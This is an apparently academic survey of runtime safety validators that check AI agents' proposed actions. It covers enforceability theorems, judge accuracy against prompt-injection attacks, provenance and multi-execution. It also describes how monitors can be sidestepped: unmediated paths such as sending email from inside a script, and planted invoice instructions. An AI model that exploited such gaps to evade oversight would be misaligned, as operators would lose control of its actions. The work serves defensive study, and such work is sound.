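# Model-agnostic runtime safety validators for AI planners: what they can and cannot guarantee

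## What a runtime validator does, and what "guarantee" means

A runtime safety validator is a program that sits between an AI system, called the planner, and the tools or machinery the planner controls. The planner proposes an action, such as sending an email, deleting a file or turning a wheel three degrees. Before the action is carried out, the validator checks it against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another action. Engineers put such checks on robots and aircraft, and more recently on software agents, which are language models that call tools such as email, payment and database interfaces.

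Engineers call a validator model-agnostic if it needs only the planner's proposed actions, not its weights or reasoning. An operator can keep the same validator when switching to another company's planner, even if the inner workings of both planners are hidden. Some claims about these validators hold for every possible planner, including those nobody has built yet, while others are observations about the few planners somebody tested. The two kinds of claims are easy to confuse because both can be reported as a number close to 100 percent.

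### From proposal to action

The planner issues a proposal, which can be an action, tool call, trajectory or whole plan. Before the system executes a proposal, the validator checks it against the specification, a set of machine-checkable rules. The check also uses the trace, which records the actions executed so far with their arguments and results. If the proposal breaks no rules, the system executes it. Otherwise, the validator either substitutes a permitted action or blocks the proposal and carries out a fallback, such as doing nothing, braking or asking a person. The system adds the executed action to the trace, and the planner issues another proposal.

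Published designs implement this loop in slightly different ways. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends a tool call, computes the state the call would produce, and checks that state against the policy. If the state violates the policy, the monitor discards it and returns structured feedback to the agent; otherwise it runs the tool and adopts the new state. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's plan before the run and then checks each tool call during it. Its monitor appends the proposed call to the trace and tests whether the longer trace breaks any rule. It also inspects the tool's result afterwards and aborts the run if the tool did not behave as described. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reduces the monitor to an initial state, a decision function, and a function that updates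 the state after each step. The update function lets the monitor keep track of earlier steps, so it can, for instance, remove a tool once the agent has read an untrusted web page.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists seven points in an agent's loop where a check could intervene. The point just before execution is the last one at which an operator can stop an action without having to compensate for it afterwards, but it is also where the check has the least information about what the agent meant to do.

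The fallback needs as much thought as the check. Doing nothing is a reasonable default for an office assistant, because blocking an email leaves things as they were. A validator for a car at speed cannot safely default to doing nothing, so it needs a fallback that has been shown to be safe.

### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works with an example that shows how much rules differ in what they demand of a validator. An assistant sends email and moves money for one user. Lightly adapted, with a dollar figure for the cap, its rules are:

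1. The assistant never emails private data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. It transfers at most 500 dollars to any one recipient in a day.
3. It sends nothing after the user revokes access.

Enforcing the revocation rule takes one bit of memory. When the user revokes access, the bit flips, and from then on the validator blocks every proposal to send.

To enforce the payment cap, the validator must keep a daily total for each recipient. If the assistant proposes sending 300 dollars to Ana on Monday, when her total is zero, the validator allows the transfer and records 300. A second proposal, for 250, would bring the total to 550, so the validator blocks it and the total stays at 300. A third, for 200, brings the total to exactly 500 and is allowed. A validator that checked each proposal alone would have allowed all three, because none exceeds 500 dollars. The validator also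 needs a clock that the planner cannot set and a reliable way to tell recipients apart. If Ana has two accounts and the validator counts them as two people, it will let her receive 1,000 dollars in one day.

The privacy rule is harder to check than the address rule, which only requires looking up the address in the approved list. Whether text contains private data depends on what the text means, and a sentence such as "she is back from the clinic on Thursday" matches no obvious pattern. The validator therefore needs a semantic judge, a fallible classifier that is often a language model. The judge can let a violating proposal through (a miss) or stop a compliant one (a false block).

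Ray compared 23 judges on 132 short instruction texts, some from ordinary tasks and some from attacks. He scored each judge by the chance that it ranks a random violating text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. For Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized model, a threshold strict enough to hold misses to about 1 percent also blocked 78 percent of the harmless texts. The instructions lacked the context of a real tool call, so the figures do not carry over directly to a working assistant, but the tradeoff between misses and false blocks still applies.

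A designer can remove the judge by making the rule stricter. If the validator blocks all email to unapproved recipients, no private data can reach them by email, and the validator only has to look up each recipient in a list. The stricter rule also causes false blocks, since most email to unapproved recipients is harmless.

A validator can answer some questions that look semantic by using records of provenance, meaning where a value or instruction came from. For example, He and colleagues enforce an airline rule that a refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. Their monitor checks this by tracking how data flows from one tool call to the next. Such records are only as good as the tracking. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the boundary between an agent's isolated environment and the outside world, and acknowledges that a monitor there can often only approximate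 provenance.

### A guarantee and a measured rate

A guarantee is a claim proved for every possible stream of proposals, under stated assumptions. Ray calls a validator sound if, for every such stream, the actions it lets through never break the policy.

The payment cap shows why the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. Let S be the recorded total for one recipient on one day, starting at 0. The validator allows a transfer of v dollars only when S + v ≤ 500, then adds v to S. A blocked transfer leaves S unchanged. Since S starts below 500 and no step can raise it above 500, it never exceeds 500, however many steps there are. This holds regardless of what produced the proposals, whether a careful planner, a hostile one, or a random number generator.

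Soundness by itself is easy to achieve, because a validator that blocks everything is sound. Ray therefore pairs soundness with transparency, which means that the validator leaves the proposed actions unchanged when they comply with the policy. The cap validator has both properties.

If the validator relies on a semantic judge, the same proof still holds, but it proves less. The validator can guarantee that no email the judge labels private goes to an unapproved recipient, but not that the labels are right. The best available evidence on the labels is a rate measured with particular planners on particular tasks. That rate may change when the planner or the tasks change, partly because planners react to being blocked. Ray ran a small language model as an agent through 949 episodes containing attacks, with and without a judge checking its calls. The stricter of two judges cut successful attacks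 from 45 to 4, while blocking 78 percent of calls. In a separate paired run of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without that judge, and 5 succeeded only with it. Those 5 make it harder to predict a validator's performance from logs of an unguarded agent.

Streamwise guarantees suit safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows up at a definite point in the trace. All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties. A liveness property, such as "every payment is eventually confirmed", requires something to happen, and blocking actions cannot make it happen.

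### What the guarantee rests on

The idea predates AI agents by half a century. The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share one computer, and Anderson (1972) reported the panel's findings in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run arbitrary programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized uses.

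Anderson set three conditions for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker could alter it. The system must always invoke it, because any program that skips the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in all cases. The report applied these conditions to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system did not qualify as the checking mechanism either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

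Control engineers arrived at a similar arrangement because they worried about complexity rather than malice. In one influential form, the Simplex architecture, a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one when needed. Crenshaw (2008) traces this architecture to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha.

An AI planner fits the role of the suspect program quite well. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a language model, in classical security terms, as an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs need validation before execution.

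Anderson's second condition, which security engineers now call complete mediation, is that no action reaches the world without passing the validator. For software agents, this is probably the easiest condition to assume and the hardest to meet. A planner that may run scripts can send email from inside a script without triggering a validator attached to the email tool. *Kairos* makes this point about monitors at the layer that dispatches tool calls, which can check only the actions an agent declares. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a design for checking AI tool calls inside an operating system's kernel, withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths from agent to system were mediated. A later count on a running machine found 59 paths, of which the kernel mediated 43, and the paper discloses six system-call paths with no gate.

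*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) bases its argument for prevention on the boundary an operator has installed, and distinguishes attempted actions from their effects. For example, a bank may reject a transfer that the validator allowed. If the validator records that transfer as completed, it will block later transfers that were within the cap.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the assistant, that means the validator's own code, the clock, the approved list, the rules as written, and the software that translates a raw call to a bank into a recipient and an amount. On a robot, it includes the sensors. Dehghantanha also counts the model's weights and system prompt as trusted components, which is sensible for a whole agent system whose security depends on how the model behaves. A model-agnostic guarantee has to leave them out, because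 otherwise each new planner would need a new guarantee.

### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

In the weakest sense, a validator is model-agnostic if its interface accepts any planner. *Metis* (2026) describes software that converts the incompatible output streams of different model providers into one ordered sequence of calls, then decides whether to permit each call before it takes effect. This is useful engineering, but it doesn't establish how safe the calls are. *Metis* presents its trace as a record for audit and does not claim to have verified the model's reasoning.

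A stronger claim is that the guarantee holds for any planner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes this claim for physical systems. It says that if a safety mechanism's output is always verifiably safe, the whole system stays safe whichever primary controller the designer chooses, whether a human operator or an autonomous system. Engineers don't need to repeat the verification when the controller changes. The paper adds that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from its mathematical model, and that designers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

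The strongest claim, that measured performance is the same for any planner, usually fails. He et al. ran their system with four language models on three sets of tasks. The validator held all four models to the same rules, and every task in all twelve combinations finished without a rule violation. But the share of the 114 retail tasks completed successfully was 35.1 percent with GPT-5.4-mini and 90.4 percent with Claude Opus 4.6.

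He and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that their monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score 100 percent. They also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the monitor enforces its rules, but weak evidence that the rules capture everything the airline or the shop wanted.

Their comparison systems show that a validator can accept any planner without guaranteeing safety for every planner. AgentSpec, a monitor that applies trigger-and-condition rules, ran with all four models, but on the airline tasks 86 percent of runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had no violations, compared with 62 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Consistent performance across the tested planners would not establish a guarantee either, because a judge that misses 2 percent of violations with each of ten planners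 may miss half of them with an eleventh that has learned to word its emails differently. Being model-agnostic also doesn't make a validator useful, since one that blocks everything is model-agnostic in all three senses.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Anderson wrote that teams of hired attackers could reveal flaws in a system, but that if a team failed to break in, the only safe conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. Much of the current evidence on language-model agents comes from tests, and often from only a few. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents, and gives seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest available rating for certainty. Proofs are limited in a different way, because a correct proof may describe a system that differs from the one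 in use.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem about validators in general | Which rules a given type of validator can enforce, whatever the planner proposes | Whether a real system meets the assumptions |
| Proof relative to a model of the world | This system stays safe under any planner while the world behaves like the model | How far the world departs from the model |
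| Machine-checked code | The code does what its formal specification requires | Whether the specification says what people meant |
| Experiment with one validator and several planners | Measured rates for those planners on those tasks | Rates for the next planner |
| Comparison with checkers that also read reasoning | How much a validator loses on those tasks by reading only proposals | Whether other planners' reasoning is as informative |
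| Test with hostile inputs | Particular attacks get through, or fail to | Attacks nobody tried |
| Records from use and incident reports | Failures of a certain kind do happen | Misses nobody noticed |

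## Theorems on which rules a validator can enforce

The most general results about validators don't depend on a particular planner. They establish whether any validator of a given type could enforce a given rule. The answer depends largely on whether the rule forbids something or requires something. Computer scientists made this distinction precise in the 1980s because the two kinds of rule need different kinds of proof.

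### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and represent a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of these sequences that comply with some rule. The definitions also apply to an AI assistant if the sequences list actions instead of states.

A property P is a safety property if every sequence that breaks the rule does so irreparably at some definite step:

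*For every sequence x outside P, there is a step n such that the first n steps of x, followed by any continuation whatever, give a sequence outside P.*

A bad prefix is a finite sequence of steps that no continuation can make compliant. For example, if the assistant sends an email after the user has revoked access, the trace through that email is a bad prefix. A good prefix is a finite sequence that still has at least one compliant continuation.

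P is a liveness property if no finite sequence is ever beyond repair:

*For every finite sequence u, there is a continuation y such that u followed by y lies in P.*

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property. However long a payment has gone unconfirmed, a later confirmation would still satisfy the rule, so the rule has no bad prefixes.

Many rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of one of each. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every sequence except those in S but not in P. The intersection of S and L is then P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite sequence had no continuation in L. All its continuations would lie in S but outside P, so removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained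 P, which contradicts the choice of S.

A designer can therefore separate out the safety part of any rule. "The assistant pays this invoice exactly once" splits into "never more than once", which is a safety property, and "at least once, eventually", which is a liveness property. A validator can enforce the first part even if it can't enforce the second.

### Monitors that stop a program

Fifteen years later, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* examined what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and terminates the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor observes only one run, so the policy has to be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. The monitor also has to decide without observing later steps. If the steps so far break the policy, it has to reject them even if a later step might repair the damage, because the program could halt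 first. Any rejection also has to come after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that a policy meeting all these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop a program enforces only safety properties.

The restriction to single runs excludes some rules about secrecy. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and one run doesn't show that. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending any message after the program has read a file. An automaton enforces it with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second state has no transition for sending.

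Monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so an operator with a long list of rules can write and check each one separately.

The converse of Schneider's theorem is false, because monitors can't enforce some safety properties. His example is a rule that limits how many seconds anyone has to wait for a resource. The rule is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor would have to stop time to prevent it. If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit.

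Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this exception into an exact condition. They separate controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Two of their rules show the difference:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request, unless it stops in the meantime.

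Both rules are safety properties. For the login rule, the monitor records the failure, counts ticks and blocks logins until enough time has passed. It can't prevent failures or ticks, but it doesn't need to, because only a login can break this rule. The fourth tick breaks the delivery rule. The monitor can't prevent that tick, and nothing before it violates the rule.

Basin and colleagues proved that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. First, every violating trace must contain a prefix that no continuation can make compliant and that doesn't end in an action the validator can observe but not prevent. Second, a computer must be able to decide which finite traces still have a compliant continuation. Third, the empty trace must comply, because otherwise the system violates the policy before it takes any action.

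The assistant's revocation rule passes this test. The validator cannot control when the user revokes access, but it can block the later email, which is the action that violates the rule. "Tell the accountant within an hour of every payment" fails because the violation occurs when the hour runs out, which the validator cannot prevent. Rules of this kind can easily be mistaken for enforceable ones because they have a clear deadline and a log will show every breach.

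### Monitors that hold actions back

Many real monitors can do more than stop a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress actions and insert others. An edit automaton can withhold a series of actions while the program continues as though they had happened, then release them all once the series complies with the policy. Databases similarly make a transaction's changes visible only when the transaction is complete.

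This extra power lets the monitor enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes satisfy it. Each time the run reaches a compliant prefix, the monitor releases all the actions it is holding. If this happens infinitely often, every action is eventually released; otherwise the run violates the property, and the monitor's output ends at the last compliant prefix.

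All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" also qualifies, provided that one confirmation settles all outstanding payments. The monitor holds payments until a confirmation arrives, then releases them along with the confirmation.

If each payment needs its own confirmation, even an edit automaton can fail. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system in which a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With several resources, the program can always open the next one before closing the last, so every resource eventually gets closed but at least one is always open. Payments can overlap in the same way: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on. The full run complies, but no prefix that includes a payment does,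 so a monitor that waited for a compliant prefix would hold the payments forever.

A more serious problem for AI agents is that the monitor must be able to fake the action it is holding back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out, because no reply will come unless the email is sent. The same applies to payments confirmed by a bank, since the bank has no reason to confirm a payment order it hasn't received.

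### Ray's theorem for irreversible actions

Ray treats irreversible actions as the normal case. He models a validator as a "gate" that allows or blocks each proposal before execution. The gate uses the history of executed actions, the proposal, and yes-or-no answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an address is on the approved list. For this theorem he assumes that the answers are correct, and he treats fallible judges separately. A blocked proposal has no external effect and is not added to the history.

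As before, soundness must hold for every stream of proposals. Transparency, defined more exactly, means that whenever the whole stream complies, the executed actions match the proposed ones after every step. Ligatti and colleagues require only that the complete output equal the complete input, which allows delay. Ray's version rules out delay, because a gate that holds a compliant payment for even one step has already changed the trace.

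The gate tracks the history with an automaton that has a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers that store values such as a user's name, and counters. Some counters are attached to keys, so the automaton can keep a separate count for each recipient even when the recipients aren't known in advance. Certain states are marked as bad, and the automaton can't leave them. An automaton recognises the good prefixes of a policy if it stays out of the bad states on exactly those prefixes.

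For the 500-dollar daily cap, the key is a pair, the recipient and the day, with the day supplied by a trusted clock. The counter holds the total for that pair, and a transfer that would take it above 500 leads to a bad state. Suppose the planner proposes four transfers to Ana on Monday:

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if executed | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | Allow | 200 |
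| 200 | 200 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| 150 | 400 | 550 | Block | 400 |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | Allow | 500 |

The gate has to allow the last transfer, of 100, because it complies given the gate's history. That history contains two transfers of 200 but not the blocked 150, so it is the same as if the planner had never tried to overspend. To freeze all transfers after an attempted overspend, an operator would need a gate that also records blocked proposals, which Ray's definition excludes.

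By his Theorem 1, a gate of this type can enforce a nonempty policy (one that at least one sequence satisfies) soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of this type recognises its good prefixes. The theorem excludes the policy that forbids everything, even inaction, which Ligatti and colleagues had found to be the only computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce.

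**From automaton to gate.** Given an automaton that recognises the good prefixes, the gate runs it alongside the planner. When the planner proposes an action, the gate looks up the state the action would lead to. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and leaves the automaton where it is. Otherwise, it allows the action and advances the automaton. The executed actions form a good prefix after every step, and a safety property can fail only through a bad prefix, so the policy holds and the gate is sound. The gate is also transparent, because a stream that complies as a whole has only good prefixes, so the automaton never reaches a bad state and the gate never intervenes.

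No gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. For any such policy, there is an infinite sequence x that breaks the policy although each of its prefixes has a compliant continuation. Suppose a transparent gate receives the actions of x one at a time. At each step, some compliant sequence agrees with x up to and including the proposed action, and transparency requires the gate to allow the action on that sequence. The gate decides only from the history and the proposed action, which are the same for both sequences, so it also allows the action on x. By induction, the gate executes all of x, which breaks the policy, so the gate is not sound.

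It remains to find an automaton that recognises the good prefixes, and the gate itself can serve as one. It runs on any finite sequence, and the sequence is rejected as soon as the gate does anything other than allow an action. A good prefix has a compliant continuation, so transparency forces the gate to allow every action in it. If the sequence contains a bad prefix, the gate must allow the actions before the violation and, because it is sound, must refuse the violating one.

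Ray's proof needs a small repair at the step where x should contradict soundness. He defines a trace as safe when it has no bad prefix, and x has none because each of its prefixes has a compliant continuation. Under that definition, a gate that allowed everything would be sound and transparent for "every payment is eventually confirmed", so the theorem would be false. The proof works if soundness also requires every infinite executed sequence to satisfy the policy, which is how Ray uses the term when he discusses the payment example. The two definitions agree for safety properties, so the gate built from an automaton keeps its guarantee.

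Ray shows that letting the gate substitute actions doesn't change which policies it can enforce, although a good substitute can be more useful than a block. In the third row of the table, for instance, the gate could have replaced the 150-dollar transfer with a 100-dollar one. A randomized gate can still enforce only safety properties if soundness and transparency must hold with probability one. If the gate asks a person to decide, the theorem applies only when that person never approves a violating action.

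### Where the planner enters the proof

The planner appears in this theorem only in the phrase "for every stream of proposals". Ray defines a proposal stream as any function from the history of executed steps to the next proposed action. A language model with a fixed prompt behaves like such a function, as does a successor model or an attacker who watches which proposals get through and adapts. The soundness proof uses no facts about the function, so swapping the planner preserves the guarantee for every policy the theorem covers, as it does for the payment cap.

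The proof does depend on the set of possible actions. If a new planner has a new tool, such as one that issues gift cards, the automaton for the payment cap has no transition for it. Someone has to decide whether a gift card counts as a transfer, and a wrong decision leaves a gap in the rule that no theorem about the old action set will reveal. The guarantee still holds for a new planner as long as that planner acts through the same interface.

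### Why a payment rule can be out of reach

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, so Theorem 1 implies that no gate can enforce it. Working through the example shows which of the gate's options fail and why.

Suppose the assistant can pay, confirm a payment, or check a balance, and the planner first proposes to pay. If the planner then confirms, the stream complies, so a transparent gate must allow the payment. But the gate has to decide before the planner proposes its next action, and the payment can't be reversed once it is allowed. Suppose the planner then checks the balance forever and never confirms the payment.

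A transparent gate cannot enforce the rule by blocking balance checks until the confirmation comes. A planner that checks the balance ten times, or a million times, and then confirms is still compliant, so the gate must allow every check. If a planner makes a payment and then checks the balance forever, the gate executes the whole stream, which breaks the rule. The gate also cannot replace the payment with a different action, because that would alter a stream that might have been compliant.

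An operator can give up some transparency and enforce a stricter rule, such as "after a payment, do nothing else until it is confirmed". This is a safety property, and the gate enforces it by blocking every action except the confirmation. Schneider uses a similar rule for a seller, who may do nothing after taking a customer's money except provide the service. He notes that the seller can still comply by doing nothing at all. Similarly, the gate can leave confirmation as the planner's only permitted action, but it can't make the planner take that action.

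The gate can enforce a deadline if it is counted in actions instead of time. It can't enforce "confirm within an hour" because, as Basin and colleagues explained, it doesn't control the clock. It can enforce "confirm before taking ten further actions" by allowing nine other actions and then blocking everything except a confirmation. The payment may still never be confirmed, but the assistant can't do any other work past that limit until it is.

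Another option is to change the tool. If the payment service lets the operator hold a transfer as a draft, and the confirmation doesn't depend on the money having moved, the validator can again withhold actions, an ability that edit automata rely on. A validator that sees a complete plan before the run begins also has more information than a gate, which sees one proposal at a time.

### Checking the rules before using them

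People sometimes write rules that a validator cannot enforce, so it is useful to check for this before the validator goes into service. Basin and colleagues showed that checking whether a rule is enforceable is PSPACE-complete when a finite automaton describes the policy. A program can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, though it may need exponential time. The problem is undecidable for pushdown automata, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in all cases. These automata add a stack, which lets them express rules such as "after a failure, undo every step in reverse order".

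Ray looks at the more basic check of whether any sequence of actions could break the rule. A rule that no sequence can break never blocks anything and probably contains a mistake. For example, a rule might block transfers only when the day's total is both above 500 and below 50.

His Theorem 6 shows that this check is also undecidable if the rule language has two counters that a rule can increase, decrease and test for zero. The proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, or subtracts one unless the counter is at zero, in which case the machine jumps to another instruction. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether it will halt.

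Ray turns any such machine into a rule. The rule's automaton has one state for each instruction, and each "tick" action by the planner carries out the current instruction and moves to the next. The halting instruction is the bad state. A second action, "safe", leads to a state from which the rule can't be broken, so the policy is never empty. Some sequence of actions breaks the rule if and only if the machine halts. A tool that could always determine whether a rule can be broken would solve the halting problem for these machines, which is impossible.

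Enforcing the same rule is easy. On each tick, the validator carries out one instruction, checks whether the next state is the halting state, and blocks the action if it is. An operator could therefore run a validator that enforces a rule perfectly, with no general way to find out whether the rule will ever block anything.

Theorem 7 describes a more limited rule language in which the check is possible, using memory polynomial in the length of the rules. Counters can only go up, and each test compares a single counter, or that counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. What happens under one key can't affect another, and separate parts of the rule set can't refer to each other. The language can still express spending caps per recipient, quotas, requirements to log in before access, and bans on sending after revocation. Daily caps don't require resetting a counter, because the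 day is part of the key and each new day gets a new counter.

Two simplifications make the check possible by reducing an infinite search to a finite one. First, a rule with a cap of 500 treats all totals above 500 alike, so the checker needs only 502 values for the counter: 0 to 500, and "more than 500". Second, although the number of recipients is unlimited, checking one representative recipient is enough, because if some sequence takes Ana over the cap, the transfers to Ana alone would do the same. The search can still be very large, because adding one digit to a cap multiplies the number of totals by about ten.

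Ray's proofs are handwritten. He also provides a script that compares the simplified counters with real ones for caps up to three and tests other parts of the argument on traces of up to five steps. He describes the script as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

Ordinary business rules can easily fall outside this language. "Never refund a customer more than they have paid" compares two running totals, and Ray notes that comparisons between counters can make a language as powerful as one whose counters can decrease. It may still be possible to analyse this refund rule, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a general checker can do so. The validator can still enforce the rule with one subtraction per refund.

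## Theorems on what proposals alone do not reveal

Suppose the assistant proposes to transfer 200 dollars to Ana. In one case, the user asked for the transfer. In the other, Ana planted the request in an invoice that the assistant read. The two proposals have exactly the same text and both are within the daily cap, but the user authorized only the first.

A validator that sees only the proposal has to treat a transfer the user requested and an identical planted one alike. Even if it decides at random, blocking such transfers with probability p, it blocks the real request with probability p and misses the planted one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A more sophisticated validator can't reduce that sum, because its input lacks the fact that distinguishes the two cases.

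### A test that swaps only the source

Ray measured how well judges use this fact when they have it. He took the final tool call from 123 tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that handle banking, travel, messaging and office work. Ordinary user requests made up 97 of the tasks, and attackers' goals made up the other 26. He made two versions of each, with the same call and instruction text, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from the output of an untrusted tool.

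A judge succeeds on a pair if it gives the unauthorised version the higher risk score, and a tie counts as half a success. A judge that sees only the action scores 0.5 by design. Ray showed three language models the source as well:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Unauthorised version scored riskier | Tied | Scored safer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
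| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

Supplying the source is therefore not enough, since the smallest model gave both versions the same score every time. The test measures sensitivity to one label, and Ray does not present the results as accuracy on real tool calls. The right answers follow from a rule he set in advance, that only the user can grant authority. A validator with a reliable source label could apply that rule directly and get all 123 pairs right without a judge.

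Outside a test, the hard part is getting a reliable label. If Ana's account number appears only in the invoice, the validator can trace it there by comparing the proposal with earlier tool results, without the planner's reasoning. If the user has also mentioned the account, the validator can't determine from the number whether the user or the invoice prompted the payment. A user who tells the assistant to pay today's invoices also gives those documents some authority, and a strict source rule would block what the user wanted.

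### Rules that no single run can break

With provenance, the missing fact at least concerns the run in progress. Some rules depend on runs that never happened. Suppose an assistant can read a confidential file on whether a colleague will lose his job, and it also books meetings that the colleague can see. The operator wants the bookings to reveal nothing about the file. Consider three possible assistants:

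- Assistant A always books 3 o'clock.
- Assistant B always books 4 o'clock.
- Assistant C books 3 o'clock if the colleague will lose his job, and 4 o'clock if he won't.

Only C leaks the secret, but A could have produced any run in which C books 3 o'clock, and B could have produced any run in which C books 4 o'clock. A rule that judges runs one at a time must therefore either allow everything C does or block something done by A or B, which are harmless.

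*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named rules of this kind. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it classifies whole systems by all the runs they could produce. The secrecy rule in the example is a form of noninterference, which *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) describes as requiring all runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets to look the same to an observer.

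Ray's theorem on enforceable rules does not cover noninterference, because he defines a policy as a set of single traces. The validator can still enforce a stricter rule that fits his definition, such as Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading the file. Under that rule, the assistant could make no more bookings once it had opened the file, even bookings unrelated to the colleague.

### Running the planner more than once

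There is a way to enforce noninterference itself without reading a program's code. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, run several copies of the program, one for each level of secrecy. With two levels, secret and public, the method works as follows:

1. The secret copy receives all the inputs. The public copy receives the public inputs, with a default value in place of each secret one.
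2. Each copy may produce output only at its own level. The system discards the secret copy's public outputs and the public copy's secret outputs.
3. When both copies need the same public input, the public copy obtains it and the secret copy reuses it, so that a user doesn't have to answer the same question twice.

Their example is a script on a webmail page that reads the user's email and puts the text into the address of an image on an outsider's server. Loading the image would deliver the email. Under multi-execution, the secret copy of the script receives the email, and the public copy receives the value "undefined" instead. Only the public copy may load the image, so the outsider learns nothing.

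Devriese and Piessens proved, for a small deterministic programming language, that every program satisfies noninterference under multi-execution, even if its timing or failure to stop would otherwise reveal the secret. They also proved that if a program already satisfied noninterference, in a strict sense that also covers whether it stops, multi-execution preserves its inputs and outputs on every run that terminates. An ordinary monitor can't achieve both. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), neither analysing a program beforehand nor watching it run can precisely detect noninterference violations, and all known techniques that avoid false alarms rely on multi-execution.

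Running the copies one after another generally multiplies the running time by the number of levels. Running them in parallel saves time but uses more memory. In an experiment with a JavaScript engine, Devriese and Piessens found that some programs even finished faster than in an ordinary run, because the copies could wait for different inputs at the same time.

For an AI assistant, the operator would have to control what the planner reads as well as what it proposes. The weights could stay hidden, but the two copies could not share a memory, since the secret copy could pass the file's contents to the public one. Language models usually generate text partly at random, which the proof for a deterministic language doesn't cover. The secrecy argument should still hold, because the public copy never receives the secret, but the two copies may start working on different plans.

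Multi-execution also prevents disclosures that the user wants. If the user asks the assistant to tell a colleague when a private appointment ends, the public copy can't do so because it has no access to the appointment. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, present a version of the method that accounts for declassification, the deliberate release of secret information. Someone still has to specify what the assistant may release and to whom.

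### The best possible trade between misses and false blocks

A validator can also fail to enforce rules about meaning, such as the ban on emailing private data to unapproved recipients, because the proposal contains only inconclusive evidence about whether it breaks the rule. Ray's Theorem 2 uses a 1933 statistical result by Neyman and Pearson to give the lowest false-block rate that any validator can achieve for a given miss rate.

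Let I be the information available before the action. A validator blocks with probability φ(I). Its miss rate β is the average of 1 − φ(I) over violating proposals, and its false-block rate α is the average of φ(I) over harmless ones. The frontier, roc(β), is the smallest α that any rule based on I can reach while missing at most a share β of violations. The best rule ranks proposals by likelihood ratio, which is how much more common such a proposal is among violations than among harmless proposals. It blocks from the top down, and may have to choose at random whether to block proposals at the cutoff.

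Suppose a validator can distinguish only three kinds of email to unapproved recipients, with these invented frequencies:

| Content of the email | Share of violating emails | Share of harmless emails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identity number | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| A remark about someone's health | 30% | 19% | about 1.6 |
| Neither | 10% | 80% | about 0.1 |

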